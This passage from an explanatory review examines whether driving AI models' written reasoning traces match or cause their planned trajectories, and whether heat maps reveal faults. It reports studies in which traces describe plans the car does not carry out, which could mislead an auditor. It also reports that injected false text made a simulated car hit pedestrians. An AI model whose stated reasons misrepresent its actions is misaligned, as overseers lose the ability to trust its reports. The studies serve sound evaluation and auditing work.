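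A developer would also have to decide how long a mismatch must last before it counts, because the car may replace a bad plan a tenth of a second later. On the 92 pairs with enough history, requiring two inconsistent plans in a row raised the Qwen judge's precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but lowered its recall from 0.88 to 0.60. None of these figures come from a test in which an alarm changed how the car drove.

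### Ten models on rare scenes

DriveAlignBench covers one model, but Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) compared ten in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second recordings from south-west Germany, selected for roadworks, accidents, bad weather, darkness and overtaking at high speed. They chose unusual scenes because almost any simple plan agrees with almost any description of a car going straight on an empty road.

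They compute a coherence score without human annotators. Each model plans five seconds of driving, which they divide into the first three seconds and the last two. For each part they look for one speed action, such as "decelerate slightly", and one steering action, such as "steer to the left". There are five possible actions of each type. This gives four comparisons per scene:

- On the trajectory side, fixed thresholds on average acceleration and sideways displacement determine the action.
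- On the text side, a small language model converts the relevant passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software compares this with a reference vector for each possible action and picks the closest.

The coherence score is the share of comparisons that match, and a scene is fully coherent if all four match. The share of fully coherent scenes ranged from 3 per cent for Molmo2-ER to 50 per cent for Cosmos-Reason2, both robotics models. Alpamayo 1.5 reached 16 per cent. Its successor, Alpamayo 2, planned the best paths of all ten models but was fully coherent in only 14 per cent of scenes, so coherence is a poor guide to how well a model drives.

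The figure for Alpamayo 1.5 is much lower than the 74 per cent consistency in DriveAlignBench, partly because it counts a scene only if all four actions match. On average, 61 per cent of the model's individual actions matched, and if matches were independent, all four would match in 0.61⁴ ≈ 14 per cent of scenes. The DriveAlignBench figure also leaves out unreliable traces, and its annotators didn't penalise a car for steering "slightly" when the trace omitted the word.

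Measurement error could account for more of it. The steering thresholds apply to displacement from the car's initial heading, without reference to the lane, which is what misled the judges in *Drive the Thoughts*. Below 60 kilometres per hour, a displacement of 0.5 metres counts as slight steering and 1.5 metres as full steering. On the 300-metre bend, a car travelling at 10 metres per second is displaced by 1.5 metres in the first three seconds. If its trace reads "keep lane", the software may record a contradiction.

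The text classifier has a similar weakness, since it always picks the closest action and its formula has no option for "not stated". The prompt for general-purpose models requires them to state all four actions, but the Alpamayo models write a single sentence in their own style. In DriveAlignBench, 40 of the 150 Alpamayo 1.5 traces contained no decision about speed.

Wagner and colleagues recognise that a weak parser could produce false disagreements. They tested theirs on paraphrases such as "speed up a little", and it classified 95 per cent correctly on average across English, Spanish and Chinese, slightly better than a much larger language model trained on driving data. But these test phrases reworded the action labels, unlike a sentence about nudging past a trash bin. The researchers also say the scores rise only a little if the second-closest action counts as a match, but for Alpamayo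 1.5 the average rises from 0.61 to 0.72, which removes more than a quarter of the mismatches. Even models that had to choose from the listed commands were fully coherent in at most half of the scenes, so widespread disagreement is still the most likely explanation, though the exact percentages for the Alpamayo models are less reliable.

### Is the stated action the better one?

When the text and the trajectory disagree, either could be the better plan. To find out which, Wagner and colleagues extracted the stated actions and ran them through a kinematic model, a set of equations for how a car of a given size moves. Each action corresponds to a fixed value. At low speed, for example, "decelerate slightly" means braking at 1.29 metres per second squared, and "steer slightly to the left" means moving 0.98 metres sideways.

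They scored both paths from 0 to 10 by comparing them with reference paths for the scene. A smooth path like the expert's scores 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores 7, a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the driving instruction scores 4, and a crash scores 0. A path that resembles none of the references starts at 3.5 and loses points for jerky or winding driving. In the table, the win rate is the share of disagreements in which the stated actions scored higher, excluding ties.

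| Model | Fully coherent scenes (%) | Win rate of stated actions (%) | Score of model's own path | Score of stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 28.6 | 86.0 | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 39.1 | 80.0 | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9 | 46.2 | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0 | 37.9 | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3 | 75.8 | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 43.5 | 67.9 | 4.40 | 4.55 |
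| Molmo2-ER | 2.7 | 79.8 | 2.15 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9 | 60.5 | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33.4 | 67.6 | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7 | 85.1 | 3.57 | 3.89 |

For eight of the ten models, the stated actions were usually better than the coordinates the models output. The researchers describe these models as planning well but converting their plans into poor coordinates. The exceptions are the Alpamayo models, which the researchers conclude are arguably right not to follow their stated actions.

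The kinematic model may account for some of the improvement. Its developers tuned it on expert driving, and it always produces a path that a car can follow. Some of the language models produced very poor coordinates, and the smaller robotics models often copied the car's past path. Replacing such output with almost any sensible manoeuvre would raise the score. The table fits this explanation, because the weakest planners gained most, the strongest lost, and all ten ended up between 3.49 and 4.69. The expert's own actions score 5.93 when driven through the same equations, which gives the comparison an upper reference point. A lower one would also help, such as the score for "maintain speed, steer straight" in every scene. If that score came close to 4, the reasoning would have contributed little.

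All of these scores are open-loop. In a separate simulator, they had a correlation of 0.59 with closed-loop results. That is stronger than the correlation for distance from the expert's path, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation in closed-loop results.

### Driving without the trace

Wagner and colleagues also tested whether the trajectory depends on the reasoning trace. They hid the trace from the part of the Alpamayo models that plans the trajectory, and stopped AutoVLA and OneVL from reasoning before they planned. The average driving score rose by 0.12 for Alpamayo 1.5, 0.04 for Alpamayo 2 and 0.16 for AutoVLA, and fell by 0.06 for OneVL. Most of these changes are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

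Another test of the two Alpamayo models raised the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely words. This made the traces progressively more random, and at high settings they turned into fragments of code mixed with characters from several alphabets. The traces became much less coherent, but the driving score fell much less sharply, and the models still planned mostly sensible paths.

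An average score can stay the same while individual plans change, so these results don't prove that the text has no influence. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested the text's influence more directly by giving models contradictory rationales for the same scene, including emergency braking and hard acceleration. The trajectories were nearly identical as long as the model had camera input or motion history.

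OneVL shows that a model's written reasoning can agree with its path without causing it. It was the most coherent of the four driving models, at 39 per cent, yet its written reasoning cannot affect its path. The model plans the path from internal values, and a separate component then turns those values into words. The text and the path can agree because both come from the same values.

### Traces as something to audit

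Wagner and colleagues conclude from the high win rates that traces are "a more trustworthy audit surface than commonly assumed". They argue that the traces describe a better plan than the one the car carries out, rather than hiding a better process. They acknowledge that their claims mostly concern the match between words and actions, and that a model's internal reasoning may differ from both.

A trace that describes better driving than the car delivers is a reason for caution before release, because an auditor who read only the text would approve the car for driving it doesn't do. The experiments on removing and corrupting the trace also support caution, since text that the planner can do without is poor evidence of what the planner will do next time. The trace is more useful as a standard to check the trajectory against, which is how Yu and colleagues use it. For that purpose, the trace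 doesn't have to cause the action, but it does have to be right about the scene, and in their data it was right two times out of three.

What a mismatch between the stated reason and the trajectory indicates depends on the model. For AutoVLA, it usually means that the trajectory is worse than the stated reason. For Alpamayo 1.5, either one is about equally likely to be worse, which fits the DriveAlignBench finding that 19 of 26 inconsistent trajectories were safe. A tester would have to measure this for each model before treating a mismatch as a failure.

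Another option is to make the text control the car. If the kinematic model always carries out the stated actions, the path can hardly differ from the text, and the average coherence score rises to 0.88 or more for every model. *Commit2Drive* (2026) observes that most work on driving models only measures or encourages consistency, while guarantees come mainly from rule-based components outside the planner. With such a component in place, the tester can concentrate on whether the stated plan is good. For now, though, the two best planners in the study would drive worse this way.

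## Does the stated reason cause the action?

When a model writes "stop" and plans a stop, the text may have shaped the plan, or both may come from the same internal values, as they do in OneVL. To find out whether a stated reason influenced the plan at all, a tester has to change something and see whether the plan changes.

### Two interventions

Suppose that the model at the crosswalk writes "Pedestrian waiting at the crosswalk, so stop and yield" and plans a stop. A tester can intervene in either of two places:

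- Edit the trace and hold the scene fixed. The tester replaces the sentence with "The crosswalk is clear, so keep the current speed", leaves the images and motion history alone, and has the model plan again. If it still plans the same stop, the meaning of the sentence made no difference.
- Remove the cited object and run the system again. The tester erases the pedestrian from the images, and the model writes a new trace and plans a new trajectory. If it still plans to stop, it did not need the pedestrian in order to stop.

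The images can affect the trajectory directly or through the trace. Editing the trace changes only the influence that passes through it, while erasing the pedestrian from the images can change both. If the trace and the trajectory both change after the pedestrian is erased, the tester learns that each responds to the pedestrian, but not that the trajectory depends on the trace. Editing the trace doesn't test whether the original trace described the scene accurately.

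A model's design determines whether the trace can affect the trajectory. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how it can in the Alpamayo models. The action expert, which plans the trajectory, reads the internal values that the language model has stored for every token it processed, including the tokens of the trace, the images, the motion history and the prompt. The trace can therefore influence the plan, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will.

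### Isolating the effect of meaning

A plan may shift after an edit for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning. Networks respond to any change in their input, so replacing "stop and yield" with "halt and give way" could move the waypoints slightly. Manalu and colleagues, who work at KAIST in South Korea, allowed for this in their October 2026 study by subtracting the effect of a paraphrase:

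Δ = D(a′, a) − D(a″, a)

Here, a is the trajectory that the model plans from its own text, a′ the one it plans from the edited text, and a″ the one it plans from a paraphrase. D is the average distance between matching waypoints. It has the same form as the average displacement error, but it compares two plans from one model and doesn't measure which is better.

For example, if reversing the stated decision moves the plan by 0.7 metres and paraphrasing it moves the plan by 0.1 metres, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 metres. If both move the plan by 0.1 metres, the change in meaning accounts for none of the movement, but a tester who hadn't tried a paraphrase would have recorded an effect.

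The tester also needs a way to judge whether 0.6 metres is a lot, because some models' plans move more easily than others'. Manalu and colleagues blanked each model's cameras, measured how far the plan moved, and expressed the effect of each edit as a percentage of that distance. A result of 20 per cent means the edit moved the plan a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

This share doesn't measure how much of a decision comes from the text and how much from the images. A driving model has probably never trained on blank images, so its response to them may be erratic. The share also depends on what the text's effect is compared with. Cercola and colleagues found that the distance Alpamayo 1.5 plans to travel depends far more on its motion history than on its cameras, so the text might look less important if its effect were compared with the effect of removing that history.

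### Five edits on four models

The KAIST researchers tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a question-and-answer dataset built on nuScenes, and 349 driving events from an NVIDIA dataset called PhysicalAI-AV. They made five kinds of edit:

- Delete removes the text.
- Filler replaces it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
- Swap inserts the decision sentence from another scene.
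- Mistake has a language model rewrite the decision, so that a nudge left past a truck on the right becomes a nudge right past a truck on the left.
- Negate cancels the decision with a fixed template, so that a stop for a pedestrian becomes a statement that the path is clear and the car should proceed.

Delete and filler both test whether the model needs any text at all, while the other three test whether the text's content matters. The table gives the average effects as percentages of the blanked-camera response, after subtracting the paraphrase effect.

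| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 |

Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning, and the largest effect was 19.46 per cent of the effect of blanking the camera. Deleting its trace changed the plan no more than paraphrasing it did. The model can evidently plan much the same path without a trace, but a false trace can change that path.

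AutoVLA showed the opposite pattern on both datasets. Removing its text changed its plan more than inserting a contradictory decision did. AutoVLA learned to plan after a block of text, so removing the block may disturb the plan regardless of the block's content. ORION responded no more to a reversed decision than to a paraphrase. Alpamayo-R1 responded to decisions that a language model had rewritten but hardly to swapped or negated ones, which is hard to explain if it uses the meaning of its text in any general way.

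The comparison may be unfair to AutoVLA and ORION. The edits that change meaning replaced the Alpamayo models' entire one-sentence traces, but only the part of AutoVLA's and ORION's longer traces that justifies the action. The rest of those longer traces still described the original scene and could have supported the original plan.

The measure also records how far a plan moves but not in which direction. A model that brakes when its text is edited to "turn right" scores as well as one that turns right. Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled in these models. But the largest effect for Alpamayo 1.5 was an average shift of 0.64 metres, growing to 2.1 metres at the end of the plan, which could matter on a narrow street.

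### Erasing the object

For the second intervention, the researchers erased the object named in each model's stated reason from every frame and camera view that showed it. They chose software that also removes shadows and reflections, because a tail light's glow on the road would reveal the erased car. After discarding flawed edits, they had 425 objects across the two Alpamayo models and AutoVLA.

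None of the new traces described the erased object as still present. This is good evidence that what the models write about objects depends on what the cameras show. The trajectories did not always change to match the new traces. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to "nudge right" because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its planned path stayed about the same.

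The researchers inspected all the pairs by hand but do not report how often this happened. They also left the motion history unchanged. If the car had already begun to slow or steer for the object, a model could repeat the manoeuvre from that history alone.

### Matching without depending

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' planned paths match the stated direction when nobody interferes. They selected traces that stated a move to the left or right and recorded which side the planned path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched the trace in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. The paths matched in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, which is about the rate expected by chance.

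AutoVLA's plans therefore match its stated decisions but depend little on them. When researchers swap or negate a stated decision, the plan barely changes. This may be because AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as part of its input. An instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path that turns left, even if the sentence had no effect on the path.

Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning influences its planned path, but the path does not reliably match the reasoning. This can happen when the influence is too weak to decide the outcome. Suppose the images and motion history alone would produce a path ending 2 metres to the right. If the text "nudge left" shifts that path 0.5 metres to the left, the car still ends up 1.5 metres to the right.

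The Alpamayo figures probably exaggerate the mismatch, because the researchers judged direction from the sideways position of the path's endpoint and describe no correction for bends in the road. Yu and colleagues, whose annotators could see the lanes, found that Alpamayo 1.5 acted consistently with most of its reliable traces. AutoVLA is less vulnerable to this error because its endpoints for different stated moves were much further apart, with 7 metres between the median endpoints for left and right.

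AutoVLA would score higher than Alpamayo 1.5 on a release test that only compared words with paths, but lower on one that only edited the words. An auditor who wants to rely on the trace needs a model to pass both tests.

### Knowing which objects matter

Erasing the object that a model names doesn't reveal whether it named the right one. *CausalDriveBench*, published in September 2026, tests this with questions about which objects affect the car. It sorts the visible objects in a scene into three kinds:

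- An active object is affecting the car now. If it had been absent for the past two seconds, the car's speed, acceleration or heading would be different.
- A dormant object has no effect now, but one physically possible change within half a second would give it one.
- A distractor is visible but is neither active nor dormant.

When a car drives through a green light, the light is active, a pedestrian standing at the crosswalk is dormant, and a vehicle parked on the shoulder is a distractor. If a model's output lists all three, it describes the scene correctly but doesn't explain why the car kept going.

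The benchmark contains 7,285 questions about scenes from nuScenes. Some are about what is affecting the car, and others are about what would happen if something changed or what would have happened if it had been different. For 1,000 of the questions about changes, the benchmark also includes a reference trajectory for the altered scene. The researchers tested ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose models.

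Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, scored highest at 70.6 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. The best driving VLA scored 69.3 per cent. Four driving models did worse than guessing, including Alpamayo 1.5, which scored 36.9 per cent.

The reliability of these scores depends on the answer key. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted a graph of causes and effects for each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46 per cent of the 3,189 valid graphs. Nine in ten corrections changed an object's causal status, most often from a cause to a distractor. Language models then helped write the questions from the corrected graphs. A later audit of 365 questions found errors in 0.82 per cent, so the reviewers seem to have caught most of the mistakes. The reference trajectories are also artificial. The researchers checked them for collisions and for leaving the road, but couldn't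 compare them with real human driving because the scenes never happened.

Models that answered questions more accurately did not plan better paths. Across the 13 models, the correlation between question accuracy and trajectory error was −0.1. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the result rules out only a strong link. Because the result compares models with one another, it also cannot show whether any one model's text influences its own plan.

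The reference trajectories provide a more direct test. The researchers described a change in words, such as the light turning red, and had each model plan again. ORION's plan stayed essentially the same in 98.7 per cent of cases. The most responsive model, WiseAD, changed its plan in the right direction in 48.7 per cent. But the images still showed the original scene, and it may be sensible for a car to rely on its cameras when a sentence contradicts them.

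The experiment with contradictory rationales has the same difficulty and is much smaller than the rest of the benchmark. It tested four models on one scene, in which a car accelerates through a green light. The five injected rationales called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo 1.5 planned nearly the same path for all five, even after the researchers hid both its images and its motion history. OpenREAD, another driving VLA, began to respond to the rationales only when its images were hidden.

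### Braking for a car that isn't there

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber AV Labs (2026) got a very different result for Alpamayo 1.5. They replaced the model's traces as it drove along empty roads in the CARLA simulator. They had first fed each model its own text through the same software and confirmed that its plan didn't change at all, so any later change came from the new text.

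Given false text about a car in the way, Alpamayo 1.5 planned to travel 0.39 metres less over the next two seconds, on average. Text about a pedestrian shortened the plan by 0.35 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These shifts are small, but their direction matches the text, and the braking shifts accumulate. In closed loop, with the false text about a car injected at every step, the vehicle travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it did with the text it generated itself.

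On a second empty road, the model got stuck in all four trials because its own traces described speed bumps and animals that were not there. When the researchers replaced these traces with an instruction to accelerate, the car completed the route every time.

ORION's plans also changed with its text, but the text's meaning had little effect. An instruction to accelerate made the car brake more. A trace that had once accompanied braking shortened the planned path by an average of 0.437 metres over three seconds. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.846 metres.

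Yet ORION's actions matched its stated intentions about speed more consistently than Alpamayo 1.5's did. ORION's agreement ranged from 74 to 100 per cent across all scene types and distances, while Alpamayo 1.5's fell to 13 per cent on the approach to a car blocking the lane. Much of that mismatch was due to timing, because Alpamayo 1.5 slowed to a crawl early and its text still gave braking as the intended action when there was little speed left to lose.

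*ORION* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, presents scenes in which the model identifies the right cause and its planned path matches its reasoning. The scrambled text still gives a tester good reason to doubt that the reasoning produced the path.

A model that acts on its text can also act on false text. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on a simulated road and gave Alpamayo 1.5 text saying that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped for a stationary car that filled the lane. With its own text, it stopped in every trial. However, Cercola and colleagues found that the same model often failed to brake for stopped cars in other simulations.

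Yu and colleagues found that false traces are not rare in this model. A tester who finds that the text influences the plan therefore has to check the text's accuracy more strictly, because errors in the text can cause driving errors.

### When fog changes both

Changing the camera images can alter both a model's stated reasoning and its planned trajectory, but this does not show that the reasoning controls the trajectory, because both may be responding to the images. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the camera images of 1,996 driving scenarios and ran Alpamayo-R1 on the clean and corrupted versions. They counted a reasoning trace as changed if even one word was different. The trajectory deviated by an average of 21.8 metres when the trace changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same.

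The figures in metres are easy to misread. By the paper's formula, the deviation combines all 64 waypoints:

√(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²) = 8r

where dₜ is the distance between the two plans at waypoint t, and r is the root-mean-square distance. Dividing by 8 gives a typical distance of 2.7 metres per waypoint when the text changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't. The ratio of 5.3 remains.

Fog can cause this pattern even if the text doesn't influence the plan. If fog hides the car ahead, the model may omit that car from its trace and also stop slowing for it. Heavier corruption would then change more traces and more trajectories, which would explain the correlation of 0.99 between the two across the eight kinds of corruption. The researchers call the relationship correlational and say that text and trajectory may simply share the same internal information. To show that the text had an effect, they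 would have needed to keep the foggy image and restore the original sentence.

A correlation can still be enough for an alarm. With the lightest noise, changes in the trace flagged 78.7 per cent of the larger deviations, with a false-alarm rate of 4.1 per cent. But the alarm needs a clean image for comparison, which a moving car does not have. A tester who has both the clean and noisy images before release can compare the trajectories directly, without using the text.

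Priyadershi and Frtunikj also limited Alpamayo-R1 to writing at most one token before it planned. Its average distance from the human driver's path rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, which suggests that writing a trace helps the model drive. The result does not show that the trace's content helps, because the limit also reduced the computation done before planning, as the researchers acknowledge. Wagner and colleagues found a slight improvement when they hid the trace from a different model, Alpamayo 1.5, but they also used a different score.

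### Training without reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained their own driving models and varied what each could learn from. Their dataset has about 50,000 samples of real driving, with explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote after seeing the human driver's path. Open-loop planning scores for the next three seconds, out of 100, were as follows:

| Images | Written reasoning | Speed, past path and route | Score |
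|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.56 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 92.58 |
| No | No | Yes | 92.92 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 54.56 |

Adding reasoning or images did not improve the score, but removing information about speed, past path and route nearly halved it. Song and colleagues hypothesize that models learn to plan from this information and write their reasoning as a by-product. The best-scoring model drove without images, as the planner of Zhai and colleagues did on nuScenes.

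Comparing separately trained models shows that a model can learn to plan well without writing reasons. As Manalu and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that a model that writes reasons ignores them. They say the study by Song and colleagues didn't directly change a trained model's text, but its current version includes such a test. When Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the trace with an incompatible one from another scene, the open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. This is weaker evidence that the model ignores the text than a nearly unchanged path would be, and they did not measure changes in the path in this test.

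In a further experiment, the researchers reversed the sideways part of the car's recorded past path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the model wrote correct reasoning for the scene, such as a left turn, but then planned a path in the opposite direction.

### Why the findings differ

Manalu and colleagues describe weak coupling and Nguyen and colleagues describe a strong causal effect, though their measurements mostly agree. Both groups found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its text more consistently than Alpamayo-R1 does, and that ORION responds mainly to the form of its text. The two groups differ in what they compare the effect with.

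Nguyen and colleagues divided the average shift in the plan by its standard deviation, which gives about −1 for the false reports of a car or pedestrian. That is large by statistical convention, but the value depends on the shift's consistency as well as its size, so a consistent shift of a third of a metre scores highly. The same shift looks small on the KAIST scale, which compares shifts with the effect of losing all camera images.

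The roads also differ. The KAIST researchers used real recordings, which resemble Alpamayo 1.5's training data. CARLA's graphics do not, and an empty road gives the model little to see. Nguyen and colleagues expect that this weakens the influence of the images, and they treat their effect sizes as upper bounds. Manalu and colleagues, however, measured single plans, so their figures omit how small effects accumulate as a car drives. Tang and colleagues recommend that future tests examine whether reasoning affects closed-loop behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues did this for Alpamayo 1.5, and Song and colleagues did it for their own model, whose closed-loop score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17 when they replaced its stated decision.

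The contradictory rationales in *CausalDriveBench* are harder to reconcile with the other results. The researchers compared plotted paths by eye, and a shift of a third of a metre would be hard to see that way. But Alpamayo 1.5 planned nearly the same path for every rationale even without images or motion history, when a small effect should have grown. Two other groups found that the model responds to injected text, so the rationales may not have reached its action expert in this test. The researchers describe no check of whether they did.

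Some of the disagreement may come from differences between model versions. The *Alpamayo-R1* paper describes a reinforcement learning stage that rewards agreement between trace and trajectory. Manalu and colleagues, who ran the released weights, say Alpamayo-R1 received only supervised training. Nguyen and colleagues, who also downloaded the released weights, attribute R1's weaker response to the missing stage. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who work at NVIDIA, do not say which training stage their copy of R1 had reached, so they may have tested a different version.

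NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026) confirms that Alpamayo 1.5 went through reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues say this is the only difference between the two versions, but NVIDIA lists a newer language model, Cosmos-Reason2, as the basis of 1.5, and Nguyen and colleagues say 1.5 also trained on more data. Any of these changes could have made 1.5 more responsive to its text. To attribute this to reinforcement learning, researchers would need to compare two copies of the same model, one trained with that stage and one without.

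## Do heat maps and other computed explanations reveal faults?

A tester can edit a reasoning trace only if the model writes one. If a system outputs only a trajectory or a steering angle, the tester has to compute an explanation from outside, and that explanation may look convincing but reveal little about the model. Researchers have tested such explanations by planting a known fault in a model and checking whether the explanation exposes it.

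### Three kinds of computed explanation

Suppose that the car at the crosswalk runs a network that turns a camera image x into a score S for "stop". An attribution method gives each pixel a value for its influence on that score and displays the values as a heat map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several versions. The simplest is the gradient:

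E(x) = ∂S/∂x

One kind of heat map shows, for each pixel, the rate at which the system's score for stopping would change if that pixel changed slightly. The tester checks whether the large values lie on a pedestrian or on the brake lights of a vehicle ahead.

The gradient can fail when a scene contains two sufficient causes. Let p stand for how visible the pedestrian is and b for how bright the brake lights are, each from 0 to 1, and suppose that the car stops for either, so that S = min(1, p + b). With p = b = 1 the score is already at its maximum, and a slight dimming of either leaves it there. Both gradients are zero, so the heat map is blank where the reasons are. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image x̄ to the real one:

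IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, the score rises over the first half of the path and then stays flat, so the pedestrian and the brake lights get 0.5 each. If the car only copies the car ahead, S = b, and the brake lights get the full 1. An accurate heat map would therefore show that the car is only copying.

A concept-based explanation tests a named idea instead of individual pixels. The tester collects images that contain the concept, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, and images that don't. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets using the network's internal values h at one layer, and its weights form a direction v. A method called TCAV then computes

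sensitivity = ∇ₕS · v

Concept sensitivity is the rate at which the stop score rises as the internal values move in the concept's direction. A high value for "brake lights ahead" and almost none for "pedestrian waiting" would suggest that the system stops because the car ahead is braking, not because it has detected the pedestrian. But the tester has to think of the concept first. A related method, CAVLI, measures how much a decision relies on a concept. The thesis that proposes it, *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), gives the example of a classifier that may label an animal a cow because of the grassland behind it.

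A counterfactual image shows the smallest change to a scene that would make the system choose a different action. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) define the idea for game-playing agents in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. For the copying car, removing the brake lights is enough to turn "stop" into "go". For a car that stops for either cause, the smallest edit has to remove both. Software searches for the edit, so the tester doesn't have to guess which object to erase.

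None of these methods guarantees a correct answer, although researchers have developed others that come with proofs.

### Highlighted regions that don't affect steering

*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) describes an early test of heat maps on a driving network. Kim and Canny trained the network to steer from a single front camera, using about 16 hours of driving in California, mostly on highways in clear daylight. The network has an attention layer that divides the image into 200 cells and gives each a weight. Cells with little weight contribute little to the steering, so the weights already form a heat map.

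A high weight means only that the later layers receive a region's content, which they may not use. The network might highlight trees and bushes where road signs often stand, for example, even when there is no sign. Kim and Canny therefore added a causal test:

1. Scatter 500 points over the image, with more of them where the weights are high.
2. Group nearby points into clusters.
3. Black out the pixels in one cluster at a time and measure how much less accurate the steering becomes.
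4. Remove from the heat map any cluster that makes no difference.

The test removed 62 per cent of the highlighted regions in one dataset and 58 per cent in another. A tester who treated every region highlighted on the original map as a reason would have been wrong about more than half of them. On the largest dataset, the network was about as accurate with attention as without it. Its average steering error was between 4.15 and 4.19 degrees with attention, compared with 4.12 and 4.15 degrees for two versions without it.

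Masking one region at a time can also discard real causes. If a car would stop for either a pedestrian or brake lights and both are in view, it still stops when the tester hides one of them, so the procedure would remove both from the map. The test also measured accuracy against the human driver, so a region could affect the steering without counting as a cause if hiding it did not increase the error. Kim and Canny excluded frames in which the car had stopped, so their percentages apply only to steering while the car was moving.

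A heat map can be hard to interpret even when a person can see that something is missing from it. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) includes driving scenes in which the attention maps fail to capture the correct cause of the car's behaviour, and acknowledges that the attention model may be unable to explain these scenes. When a tester sees no highlight on a pedestrian, either the driving or the explanation could be at fault.

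### Heat maps from random networks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks on explanation methods. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, one layer after another from the output down, and recomputed the heat map each time. A random network has learned nothing, so a method that produces the same map for it can't help find faults in the trained one. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. An explanation of that network should differ from that of a network trained on the correct labels.

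The plain gradient passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several layers. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained model.

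A method whose heat maps don't depend on the model could clearly outline the pedestrian at the crosswalk even if the car had learned nothing about pedestrians. Researchers also group heat maps from many failures to look for a common cause. This can work only if the individual maps depend on the model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the first check depends on the images. Its experiment used images containing two objects and compared a random network's maps with those of two trained networks, one that identified the first object and one that identified the second. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object and passed. This version is closer to the crosswalk problem, where the tester needs to know which of two visible things the car responds to. But passing either version shows only that a map depends on the model, and a tester also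 needs the map to reveal a fault that nobody has pointed out.

### Bright marks and false alarms

Heat maps famously revealed that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether such a discovery depends on what the classifier has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of images. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog images and 20 per cent of the cat images, so it helped to predict the answer. In the second, it appeared on half the images of each animal. The third had no watermarks.

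The first group of networks did learn the shortcut. Their score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for these networks, but they also highlighted it for the other two groups. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance the maps assigned to that area. Whether the watermark had predicted the animal during training explained at most 3 per cent.

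The highlights may have been correct. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 on the first set, so the mark influenced them. A network trained on watermarked images of both animals may also process the mark in order to discount it. A heat map can therefore correctly highlight a region that affects the output and still mislead a tester who takes the highlight as evidence of a shortcut. Brake lights are bright and have sharp edges, so a map might highlight them for a car without this fault as well as for the copying one.

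### Models built to rely on a false cue

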